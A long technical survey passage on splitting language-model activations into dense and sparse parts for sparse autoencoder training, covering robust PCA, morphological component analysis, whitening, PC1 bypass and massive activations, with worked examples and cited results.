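Mathematicians studied how to separate dense and sparse structure long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) asked when one can recover both parts of a matrix $X = L + S$, where $L$ has low rank and most entries of $S$ are zero. For example, if each column of $X$ is a frame of surveillance video, the still background would form $L$ and people walking past would form $S$.

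Their method solves

$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\,\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } L + S = X$$

The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of $L$'s singular values, which measure its extent along orthogonal directions. Minimizing it encourages low rank, just as minimizing $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $S$'s entries, encourages sparsity. Candès and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one over the square root of the matrix's longer side, so it needs no tuning.

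Some matrices can't be split uniquely into a sparse part and a low-rank part. For example, a matrix with a one in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else is both sparse and of rank one, so it could belong to either part. Candès and colleagues exclude such cases with an incoherence condition, which requires the low-rank part to be spread over many rows and columns. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how far it is from an even spread. They also assume that the nonzero entries of the sparse part $S$ are in random places, because a sparse part that fills a single column would also have low rank.

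Under these conditions, the method recovers both parts of an $n \times n$ matrix exactly, with probability close to one. The rank of $L$ can be as large as a constant times $n/(\gamma \log^2 n)$, and a fixed fraction of the entries of $S$ can be nonzero, however large their values.

Massive activations probably violate the incoherence condition, because they occur in only a few entries at a few tokens. Suppose $X$ has 1,000 rows, one per token, and 768 columns, and the first token has a value of 100 in three columns. A matrix containing only these three values is very sparse and has rank one. If they belong to $L$, then $\gamma$ is at least 1,000, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

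The method would still label the three values sparse, because assigning them to $L$ adds a penalty of $100\sqrt{3} \approx 173$, whereas assigning them to $S$ adds $300/\sqrt{1000} \approx 9.5$. If the same three columns were large on many tokens, the method would continue to label them sparse until about a third of all tokens had them. PCA puts the same values in PC1, which PC1 bypass treats as dense, so the two methods give opposite labels to the same values from the same language model.

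Robust PCA also uses a different kind of sparsity from an SAE. It requires most entries of $S$ to be zero, but a single active latent usually changes every entry of an activation. Across many tokens, the SAE's sparse part $Dz$ isn't mostly zeros and isn't low rank, so it fits neither $S$ nor $L$. Engels and colleagues note that robust PCA doesn't directly apply to learning an autoencoder.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Robust Principal Component Analysis and Its Variants* (2018) describes an analysis in which some entries are more likely than others to be nonzero, and a version that allows a small noise term $N$ in $X = L + S + N$. With noise, recovery is only approximate, and the bound on the squared error grows with the square of the noise level. SAEs often leave much of the variance unexplained, so this bound would be loose for them.

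### Two dictionaries

Morphological component analysis allows the sparse part to have its own dictionary. Kutyniok (2011), in *Data Separation by Sparse Representations*, traces it to the problem of separating spikes from sinusoids, as in a recording with a few clicks and a few pure tones. A click needs one element from a dictionary of time points but many from a dictionary of frequencies, while a tone needs one frequency but many time points. The method joins the two dictionaries and looks for the description of the signal with the fewest nonzero coefficients, in practice by minimising the sum of their absolute values.

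The guarantee depends on the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length elements of the joint dictionary. If a description uses fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

elements, it is the only description that short, and the minimisation finds it. For spikes and sinusoids in a signal of 1,024 samples, $\mu = 1/32$, which allows 16 elements. A stronger result for two orthonormal bases allows 29.

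SAE dictionaries are too coherent for this guarantee. The Welch bound implies that 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have a coherence of at least 0.019, however evenly they are spread. Even at that minimum, the guarantee covers at most 26 active latents, which is near the bottom of the usual range for L0. Real dictionaries are much less evenly spread, and one antipodal pair with a cosine of −0.96 reduces the limit to a single active latent. Because the theorem covers the worst case, a split that fails its condition may still be unambiguous, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

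Morphological component analysis also requires each component to be hard to represent sparsely with the other's dictionary. Dense latents violate this requirement, since an ordinary SAE can represent a dense direction on any one token with one or two of them. A dense direction differs from a sparse one in how often it is active, but morphological component analysis doesn't use that information because it treats each signal separately.

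The method also assumes that the two dictionaries are available in advance. Researchers can choose them from known mathematical families or learn them, but Kutyniok notes that learning requires separate training data for each component. Audio engineers can get such data by recording a violin without a piano, but nobody has a set of language model activations that contains only the dense part. *A Dynamic Mode Decomposition Approach to Morphological Component Analysis* (2025) also observes that there is often no procedure for dividing one learned dictionary into several.

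### The model of Tasissa and colleagues

The closest precedent for the general equation comes from Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*. They write a signal as

$$y = Ax + Bu$$

where $u$ is sparse and $x$ is not. In the notation for activations, $A$ is $U$, $x$ is $c$, $B$ is $D$ and $u$ is $z$. There is no mean or error term in their uniqueness theorems.

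Suppose both dictionaries and the set of active latents are known. Then the split is unique if the active latents' directions are linearly independent and the smallest angle between their span and the dense subspace is greater than zero. The two spans then share only the zero vector, so a change in one part can't be cancelled by a change in the other. If the set of $s$ active latents is unknown, any $2s$ columns of $D$ must be linearly independent, and the angle must also stay above zero when the true set is joined with any other set of up to $s$ latents.

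Tasissa and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition for the case where the active set is known:

$$s < \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}\,\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest inner product between perpendicular unit vectors spanning the dense subspace and perpendicular unit vectors spanning the active latents. A larger dense component makes uniqueness harder to guarantee. With $\mu = 0.02$, uniqueness is guaranteed for up to 49 active latents if there is one dense direction, but for only ten if there are 24.

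Tasissa and colleagues find the split by minimising $\|Ax\|_2^2 + \|u\|_1$ over all exact decompositions. They prove that this works, assuming that the rows of both dictionaries are random draws and that the two dictionaries overlap very little. The permitted overlap shrinks as the dense coefficients grow. Trained dictionaries aren't random, and PC1 coefficients can be very large, so language models are a difficult case. In simulations with random matrices, recovery failed more often when the number of dense columns rose from a tenth of the signal's dimension to half of it. Tasissa and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap between the two spans.

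The same pattern appeared when they trained a dense and sparse autoencoder to remove noise from photographs. With heavy noise, the quality score was 23.31 when one of its 64 filters was dense and 20.09 when 32 were. A purely sparse network with a separately learned bias for each filter performed about as well as the best dense and sparse autoencoder at every noise level. After training, it had a few dense filters with small biases, many sparse filters, and some that were never active.

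This resembles SAEs, which learn a few dense latents without being designed to. It also shows that an explicit split does not necessarily improve reconstruction over a dictionary that can form its own. In the photographs, the dense filters captured smooth areas and the sparse filters captured edges, which partly explains the two parts. Nobody has an equally simple description of the dense and sparse parts of a language model's activations.

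Low rank may not distinguish the dense part from the sparse part in some activations, because the sparse features may also lie in a low-rank subspace. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that the outputs of attention layers occupy a limited subspace. Initialising SAE latents inside that subspace and using an optimiser suited to sparse updates cut dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B.

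### Why the split is ambiguous

Even a correct dense subspace has no preferred axes. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$Uc = (UR)(R^{-1}c)$$

so the columns of $UR$ fit exactly as well as those of $U$. The earlier swap of two always-present directions for their sum and difference is one example. PCA's choice of axes is only a convention. A one-dimensional component avoids this problem, since $R$ is then a single number that can only rescale or flip the direction.

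Kutyniok points out that a split can be unique even when the coefficients within each part are not. The choice of axes doesn't matter if the goal is only to remove the dense part, but it does matter for interpreting the individual coefficients in $c$.

Overlap between the two parts is more damaging because it changes the split. Suppose the dense direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and a sparse feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. When the feature fires at strength 10, it contributes $(6, 8, 0)$ to the activation. Projecting the activation onto the dense direction then gives a dense coefficient that is 6 higher because of the feature, and leaves only $(0, 8, 0)$ of the feature's contribution for the dictionary. An SAE trained on the remainder would learn the direction $(0, 1, 0)$, which has a cosine of only 0.8 with the feature's original direction.

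If the dense signal itself always has strength 20, the activation is $(20, 0, 0)$ without the feature and $(26, 8, 0)$ with it. At least three descriptions fit both tokens exactly, each with one active latent when the feature is present:

| Sparse direction | Latent value | Dense coefficient with the feature | Dense coefficient without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 8 | 26 | 20 |
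| (0.96, 0.29, 0) | 27.2 | 0 | 20 |

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem of Tasissa and colleagues. If the sparse direction is known to be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the second entry of the activation gives a latent value of $8/0.8 = 10$, and the dense coefficient must be $26 - 6 = 20$. The ambiguity arises because an SAE has to learn the direction as well. In general, for any matrix $A$ with one row per dense direction and one column per latent,

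$$Uc + Dz = U(c - Az) + (D + UA)z$$

We can therefore add or subtract any amount of the dense directions from any latent's direction without changing the reconstruction or L0, as long as the dense coefficients compensate. With 24 dense directions and 16,384 latents, $A$ has 393,216 free entries. This freedom adds to the non-uniqueness that Delisle and Tan found inside the dictionary, where PC1 has no unique sparse code.

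In practice, the dense coefficients are often a linear function of the activation, which restricts the choice. In the example, the formula $x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$ gives the clean value of 20 on both tokens. But to stay clean for every sparse feature, such a formula would have to give zero on every feature direction. The directions in a large dictionary normally span the whole activation space, and in that case only the formula that is always zero meets this condition. Any other linear dense component will pick up some sparse features, though perhaps only weakly.

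The training penalties then determine which description is learned, regardless of what the model represents. With dictionary columns of length one, an L1 penalty on the latents favours the second row of the table, because it has the smallest latent value. Tasissa and colleagues also penalise the squared size of the dense part, which favours the third row. In that row, the dense coefficient is zero on exactly the tokens where the sparse latent has absorbed the dense signal.

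The third row resembles a known failure of ordinary SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes feature absorption, in which a latent fails to activate where it should, to sparse features that occur only alongside denser ones. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the punctuation direction in its comma latent. Such hierarchies also conflict with robust PCA's assumption that nonzero entries are placed at random.

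One could instead choose the description in which the dense coefficient doesn't depend on the sparse features. This rule correctly selects the first row in this example, but it assumes that dense and sparse signals are independent in the model, and some probably aren't. A feature for greetings, for instance, appears mostly near the start of a text, where a position signal also has unusual values. Forcing the two to be uncorrelated would move part of the position signal into the greeting latent.

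## Centring and whitening activations before training

The simplest dense component is a constant vector, such as the mean activation or an SAE's learned bias. It is the same for every token, so it can't capture changes in a sparse feature's activation. Some developers also rescale the activations, either token by token or direction by direction. Rescaling affects what the dictionary learns because it changes which errors add most to the loss.

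### The mean and the learned bias

Centring subtracts the mean activation $\bar{x}$ from every activation and adds it back to the reconstruction. The dictionary still has to account for all the variance. FVU measures the SAE's error relative to the error from always predicting the mean, so centring alone does not count as an improvement.

The mean isn't always the best constant to subtract for a sparse code. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 10% of tokens and is absent from the rest. Its average strength is 1, so the mean contains one unit of its direction. After centring, the feature has strength 9 where it is present and −1 elsewhere. An SAE without a bias would need a second latent, pointing the opposite way and active on the other 90% of tokens, so centring alone would have created a dense latent from a sparse feature.

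A learned bias can correct this by moving to the point where no features are active. In the baseline SAE that Gao and colleagues describe, the encoder subtracts a learned vector from the activation and the decoder adds it back. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) equates this vector with the "centering term" of the decomposition. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean first and then train a bias that starts at zero, so the mean is only a starting point.

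A few extreme activations can make the mean a poor initial value for the bias. If an entry is 3,000 on 1% of tokens and near zero on the others, its mean is about 30, a value that no token has. The training recipe from SAEBench instead starts the bias at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Outliers affect the geometric median much less than the mean.

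Centring and scaling can be folded into the encoder's weights and bias after training. An encoder that computes $W(x-\bar{x})/s + b$, where $s$ is a fixed scale, gives the same output as one that applies weights $W/s$ and bias $b - W\bar{x}/s$ to the raw activation. Gerasimov and colleagues fold the mean and standard deviation into their SAEs in this way, so the finished SAEs are of the ordinary kind.

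### Rescaling each token

Dividing all activations by one fixed number also removes nothing. Lieberum and colleagues do this for Gemma Scope so that the average squared length is one. Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a common scale lets developers use the same sparsity penalty across them.

Per-token normalisation is a bigger change. Gao and colleagues take each activation, subtract the average of its entries, and divide the result by its length. For example, (3, 4, 5) becomes (−1, 0, 1) and then about (−0.71, 0, 0.71). The activation (30, 40, 50) gives the same vector, so the dictionary no longer has to represent an activation's length. Subtracting the average also removes the direction along which all entries rise together.

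Recovering the original activation requires both discarded numbers, the average entry and the length, so Delisle and Tan count them as two extra coefficients per token. The average entry is a one-dimensional dense component, with a fixed direction and a coefficient for every token. The length multiplies the whole reconstruction, so it is not a component of this kind.

Normalising every activation to the same length greatly reduces the influence of massive activations on training and scoring. Delisle and Tan measured this with content error, which is FVU restricted to the variance outside PC1. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content error was 10.9 times total FVU on the original scale and 1.03 times on the normalised scale.

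This makes the score more informative but doesn't necessarily improve the SAE. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with and without per-token normalisation and scored both on the original scale. Normalisation barely changed content error on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised content error from 0.32 to 0.47, and the language model's loss with the SAE spliced in from 2.50 to 2.66. A likely reason is that restoring the activation's original length also magnifies the error. A 1% error on an activation of length 10,000 becomes an error of 100, which is larger than many ordinary activations.

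Developers can also limit the effect of extreme tokens without normalising the rest. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes capping lengths at about the 95th percentile, in data where the longest activation is about 15 times the median. Delisle and Tan left out every training activation longer than ten times the median. On GPT-2, the resulting SAE was slightly better on ordinary tokens, but its error over all tokens was 3.5 times that of guessing the mean, because it had never learned to reconstruct the extreme tokens that dominate the total.

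Another approach keeps length in the reconstruction but reduces its effect on which latents are active. An ordinary encoder scores each latent by an inner product, which grows with both the activation's length and how well its direction matches the latent's. Transformer layers, however, typically normalise the residual stream before using it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Length still has some effect, because adding a later layer's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

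Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by the activation's length raised to a learned power $a$. A power of one gives the ordinary score, and a power of zero ignores length. On Qwen3-8B, the learned power was about 0.26 when all latents shared one. When each latent had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Fixing the power at zero made training collapse, because the decoder still has to reproduce each activation at its full length.

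With separate powers, accuracy on single-latent probes rose from 0.667 to 0.813, while the variance explained stayed at about 77%. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents seem to have detected the length of the activation. Its latents with no counterpart in the new dictionary were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest quarter. But the share of latents that a language model could explain remained near 20%, and sentiment probes got slightly worse.

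### Removing top components from word vectors

Researchers were removing shared structure from language representations before anyone trained SAEs on transformers. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The word vectors shared a nonzero mean, with a length between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's length. After centring, about ten of the 300 dimensions held much more variance than the rest.

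"All-but-the-Top" corrects word vectors by subtracting their mean and then removing the top few principal components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. It removes three from word2vec and two from GloVe. PCA is usually used the opposite way, to keep the strongest components and drop the weakest.

Mu and Viswanath then compared the similarity of word vectors with human judgements of how similar the words are. Agreement improved on most datasets. For GloVe, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words but fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on another set. Scores on word analogies improved by less than one point, probably because an analogy subtracts one word vector from another, which already cancels much of what they share.

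They also found that the top two components largely encode word frequency. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that frequency is arguably unrelated to a word's meaning, so removing it should help with similarity tasks. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to context-dependent vectors from pretrained models.

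Word similarity can be measured without restoring the deleted components. But an SAE's reconstruction has to go back into the language model, which may need those components, so a method for SAEs must either add them back or avoid removing them.

### How PCA whitening works

Whitening keeps every direction and gives them all the same variance. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. PCA factors it as $\Sigma = E\Lambda E^{T}$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The whitened activation is

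$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2}E^{T}(x-\bar{x})$$

From right to left, this formula centres the activation, rotates it onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The covariance of $y$ is

$$\Lambda^{-1/2}E^{T}\,\Sigma\,E\,\Lambda^{-1/2} = I$$

so the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The SAE encodes $y$ and produces a reconstruction $\hat{y}$, which the inverse steps return to the original scale:

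$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + E\Lambda^{1/2}\hat{y}$$

If $e_i$ is the error along component $i$ on the original scale, the squared error in the whitened space is

$$\|y-\hat{y}\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{e_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

With two components of variance 100 and 1, the costs change as follows:

| Mistake | Average cost before whitening | Average cost after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 along the first component | 1 | 0.01 |
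| Error of 1 along the second component | 1 | 1 |
| Ignoring the first component | 100 | 1 |
| Ignoring the second component | 1 | 1 |

Whitening gives every principal component the same variance. If activations have two components and the first holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that leaves out the second can still explain 99%. After whitening, leaving out the second loses half the variance. At the middle layer of GPT-2, whitening reduces PC1's share of the variance from about 97% to 1/768, or 0.13%.

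Whitening is therefore a softer alternative to a separate dense component. The whole activation still goes through the dictionary. A signal that varies on every token still does so in the whitened space, and the SAE must either use latents for it or leave it in the error, but the signal has much less weight in the training loss. The drawback is that undoing the whitening multiplies any error along PC1 by PC1's large standard deviation.

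Directions with almost no variance cause the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies their noise. Implementations therefore add a small constant to each variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan set this constant to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In their Qwen-2.5-7B activations, everything outside PC1 amounts to only about 0.12% of the total variance, so at most a dozen other components can have a variance above the constant. Whitening therefore mainly shrinks PC1 in that model and leaves most other directions in their original proportions. It lowered content error by 39.4%, about as much as PC1 bypass did, but multiplied total error by 2.4. On the other three models, content error changed by less than 2%.

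### Better probes and worse reconstruction

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents at several levels of sparsity, each on 500 million tokens. This gave 20 matched pairs, with and without whitening, which they scored on SAEBench. The averages were:

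| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

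Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

Probing clearly improved for both designs. The other two measures improved only for ReLU SAEs, since the TopK differences are small enough to be chance. The ReLU perturbation score rose by 372%, but it started near zero, and whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both measures. The TopK comparison is also better controlled, because whitening changes the scale of the latents, so the same ReLU penalty can produce a different L0.

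Sarawatula and Klindt call the drop in reconstruction quality minor, but it looks larger when measured as error. For TopK, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose by about a quarter, from 0.163 to 0.206. The share of the loss not recovered more than tripled, from 1.0% to 3.2%, which anyone splicing the SAE into the model would notice.

An SAE can reconstruct activations better than another and still do worse on probes, because reconstruction and probing measure different things. Suppose a concept such as sentiment lies along the component with variance 1 in the earlier example. An SAE that reconstructs only the high-variance component has an FVU of 1% and no latent for sentiment. A second SAE captures sentiment perfectly but misses a tenth of the variance along the high-variance component. Its FVU is ten times as high, but only it would do well on a sentiment probe.

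This account needs a qualification for Sarawatula and Klindt's experiment, because they describe computing the reconstruction loss after inverting the whitening. If so, training weighted errors as on the original scale, and whitening must have acted through the encoder and the sparsity rule. It could have done so by changing the size of the latents. With decoder columns of length one, a change of one standard deviation needs a latent value of 10 along the first component and 1 along the second before whitening, but 1 along either afterwards. Under TopK, the second component's latents would then be more likely to be active. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noise directions too much importance, which would explain the worse reconstruction, but this explanation fits a loss measured in the whitened space better than the one they describe.

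They also offer a geometric argument. They simulated two sparse sources mixed into two dimensions and tried about a million pairs of candidate directions. Before whitening, the pair that gave the sparsest code was not the pair closest to the true sources, but after whitening the two pairs roughly coincided. This is expected because whitening makes the directions of independent sources perpendicular when there are as many sources as dimensions. But an SAE has to find many more features than dimensions, and they cannot all be made perpendicular. The simulation therefore shows how whitening could help, but not that it helped in this way in the language models.

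Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that relies on whitening, gives further evidence that probes don't depend on good reconstruction of high-variance directions. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so ICA looks for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, such as coordinates that are near zero on most tokens and large on a few. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Its directions were competitive with public SAEs in sparse probing and consistently better than principal components, although ICA finds at most one direction per dimension. Massive activations made ICA harder to fit too. With a million activations from GPT-2 small, the fit fully converged at only two of 12 layers, compared with eight when Liu and Han first divided each activation by its length.

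### Starting latents where the activations are

If whitening wastes latents on directions that contain little but noise, the waste should be greatest where activations barely use part of their space, as in the outputs of attention layers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* measures this with effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions when activations extend equally in all of them and falls as a few directions dominate. Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Keeping the top 39% of directions recovers over 99% of the loss.

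Active subspace initialisation accounts for this structure without removing or rescaling anything. Before training, the researchers find the directions along which the centred activations vary most, typically the top 768 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. They project the SAE's random decoder directions onto this subspace and copy the result to the encoder. Training then proceeds as usual, without constraining the latents to the subspace.

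The purpose is to prevent dead latents, defined in this study as latents that are never active over ten million tokens. On average, only 19% of a random direction's squared length lies within a given 768-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. A latent that starts mostly outside the directions the activations occupy responds weakly, so it may never be among the $k$ largest and never receive a gradient. The researchers found that low effective rank correlates strongly with dead latents, but they did not determine the exact cause.

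In an SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, the new starting point cut dead latents from about 16,144 to four and lowered normalised error from 0.334 to 0.317. The usual remedy, an extra loss term that revives dead latents, left about 55 dead and an error of 0.322. With a million latents, many remained dead until the researchers also changed the optimiser. The method does little or nothing when training begins with a high L0 and gradually lowers it, apparently because the latents drift out of the subspace early on.

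The additional latents appear to be about as interpretable as the old ones. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 latents from the new SAE had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 from the ordinary one.

Active subspace initialisation made almost no difference on the residual stream, which the researchers attribute to the stream's nearly full rank. But their rank estimates exclude activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean, because such outliers inflate the variance along certain directions. These outliers probably include the massive activations that cause PC1 to account for most of the variance in Delisle and Tan's measurements.

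## Removing the first principal component and adding it back

PC1 bypass keeps a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), out of the sparse dictionary. Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 from the activations, train an SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. In most of the ten language models they studied, PC1 accounted for so much of the variance that reconstruction error looked far too low and the top of importance rankings filled with latents that did not reappear when they retrained the SAE.

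### Why one direction dominates the middle layers

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write the extreme values. Later sublayers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same entries, so the extreme values persist until a few of the last sublayers cancel them by writing opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the fourth of 64 sublayers and disappear at the 62nd.

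The affected entries always rise together in nearly the same ratio, so massive activations lie close to a single line. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation of length 3,000 along this line, while the others have length 50 and point in many directions. The rare tokens contribute a variance of about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3000^2 \approx 89{,}000$ and the rest contribute about 2,500, so the first principal component accounts for about 97% of the total variance.

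Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest squared singular value of the activation matrix is at least $M + \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, nearly all the squared length lies along one direction. The theorem applies to activations before centring, so it isn't strictly about PC1. To test the cause, the researchers deleted what the first MLP in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, and the activations in later layers no longer collapsed onto one direction.

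In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 5% in the token embeddings, about 93% at layers 3 to 5, and 45% at layer 10. In three untrained copies of the model, the share stayed near 5% at every layer, so PC1's dominance comes from training.

The tokens responsible for PC1's large share differ between models. Leaving out the first position cuts the share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma 2 2B, leaving out the first position only cuts it from 77% to 67%, but leaving out all special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, cuts it to 15%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without special tokens, so skipping them would not solve the problem in that model.

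### Many exact codes for one direction

A TopK SAE can represent a signal along one direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is $10v$, where $v$ is a vector of length one along PC1. One latent with direction $v$ and value 10 reproduces it exactly. So do two latents at 60 degrees on either side of $v$:

$$d_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_- = \tfrac{1}{2}v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u$$

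Here $u$ is any vector of length one perpendicular to $v$. If both latents have value 10, the parts along $u$ cancel:

$$10\,d_+ + 10\,d_- = 10\,v$$

For a signal of strength $a$ and an angle $\theta$, each latent needs the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Any angle below 90 degrees works, and in GPT-2 $u$ can point anywhere in a 767-dimensional space. TopK adds no penalty for the second latent if one of the $k$ places is free. A signal that can be positive or negative needs a second pair of latents pointing the opposite way.

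Two training runs can therefore learn very different latents and both reconstruct PC1 perfectly. If one run uses $u$ and the other uses a direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, the cosine between any latent from the first run and any latent from the second is at most $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$.

Ablation is misleading for such latents. Removing $d_+$ leaves a reconstruction of $5v - 8.66u$, with a squared error of 25 along PC1 and 75 outside it. The original signal lay entirely along PC1, so the 75 comes from the $u$ component of $d_-$, which $d_+$ no longer cancels. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 100 along PC1 and none outside it. When each latent is at 80 degrees to PC1, removing one gives a total squared error of about 829, more than eight times the error from removing both.

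Delisle and Tan prove this only for a signal confined to one direction, but they found the same pattern in SAEs trained on real activations. They measure a latent's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between the two directions. In each model, 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of those in use, have intermediate alignment, which starts at 0.01 or 0.03. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles because together they cover PC1. An alignment of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so tiles can leave large errors when their partners are missing. At most 2.6% of tiles recur in another run. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries have none. Gemma 2 2B has two, matching the PC1 pair that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in Gemma Scope.

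To test whether lost cancellation explains the ablation damage, one experiment removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lies outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This still did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 71% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

PC1 matters more when many of the latents aligned with it are removed together. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the 141 latents most aligned with PC1 raised the loss by 7.7. Removing only their component along PC1 raised it by 6.1, and removing only the rest of their contribution raised it by 0.7. A single latent's importance score therefore doesn't measure its share of PC1's importance.

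### Important latents that do not recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents. One might expect the latents that matter most to the model to recur more often than the rest.

In models where PC1 is dominant, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents recur across training runs less often than random ones. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and four latents per activation dimension on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, usually with five seeds per model. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents did not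 recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, did not show this pattern, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 recurred.

This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents which rarely recur have little effect. But they measured the effect by masking random sets of latents on GPT-2, and tiles are so rare that a random sample contains few of them.

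Delisle and Tan also find a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across whole dictionaries. Massive activations may also have had less influence on Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their SAE with $k = 64$ explained 89% of the variance, compared with 99.6% for Delisle and Tan's SAEs at a neighbouring layer of GPT-2.

Five million tokens is very little training data for an SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after five million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Delisle and Tan train every seed for a given model on the same five million tokens, so a latent that recurs across seeds might not appear in an SAE trained on more text.

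### The error that PC1 hides

PC1 also distorts reconstruction scores. Errors along PC1 and errors outside it are perpendicular, so their squares add up to the total squared error. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$FVU_{total} = w_1\,FVU_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,FVU_{content}$$

where $FVU_{content}$ is the content error. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total. Dropping that term gives

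$$FVU_{content} \approx \frac{FVU_{total}}{1-w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.9685 and total FVU is 0.00443, so the rule predicts a content error of $0.00443/0.0315 \approx 0.141$, which matches the measured value. A second GPT-2 experiment had a total FVU of 0.0048 and a content error of 0.139, which implies a PC1 share of about 96.5%, close to the direct measurement.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme case. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the content error is about 890 times the total FVU.

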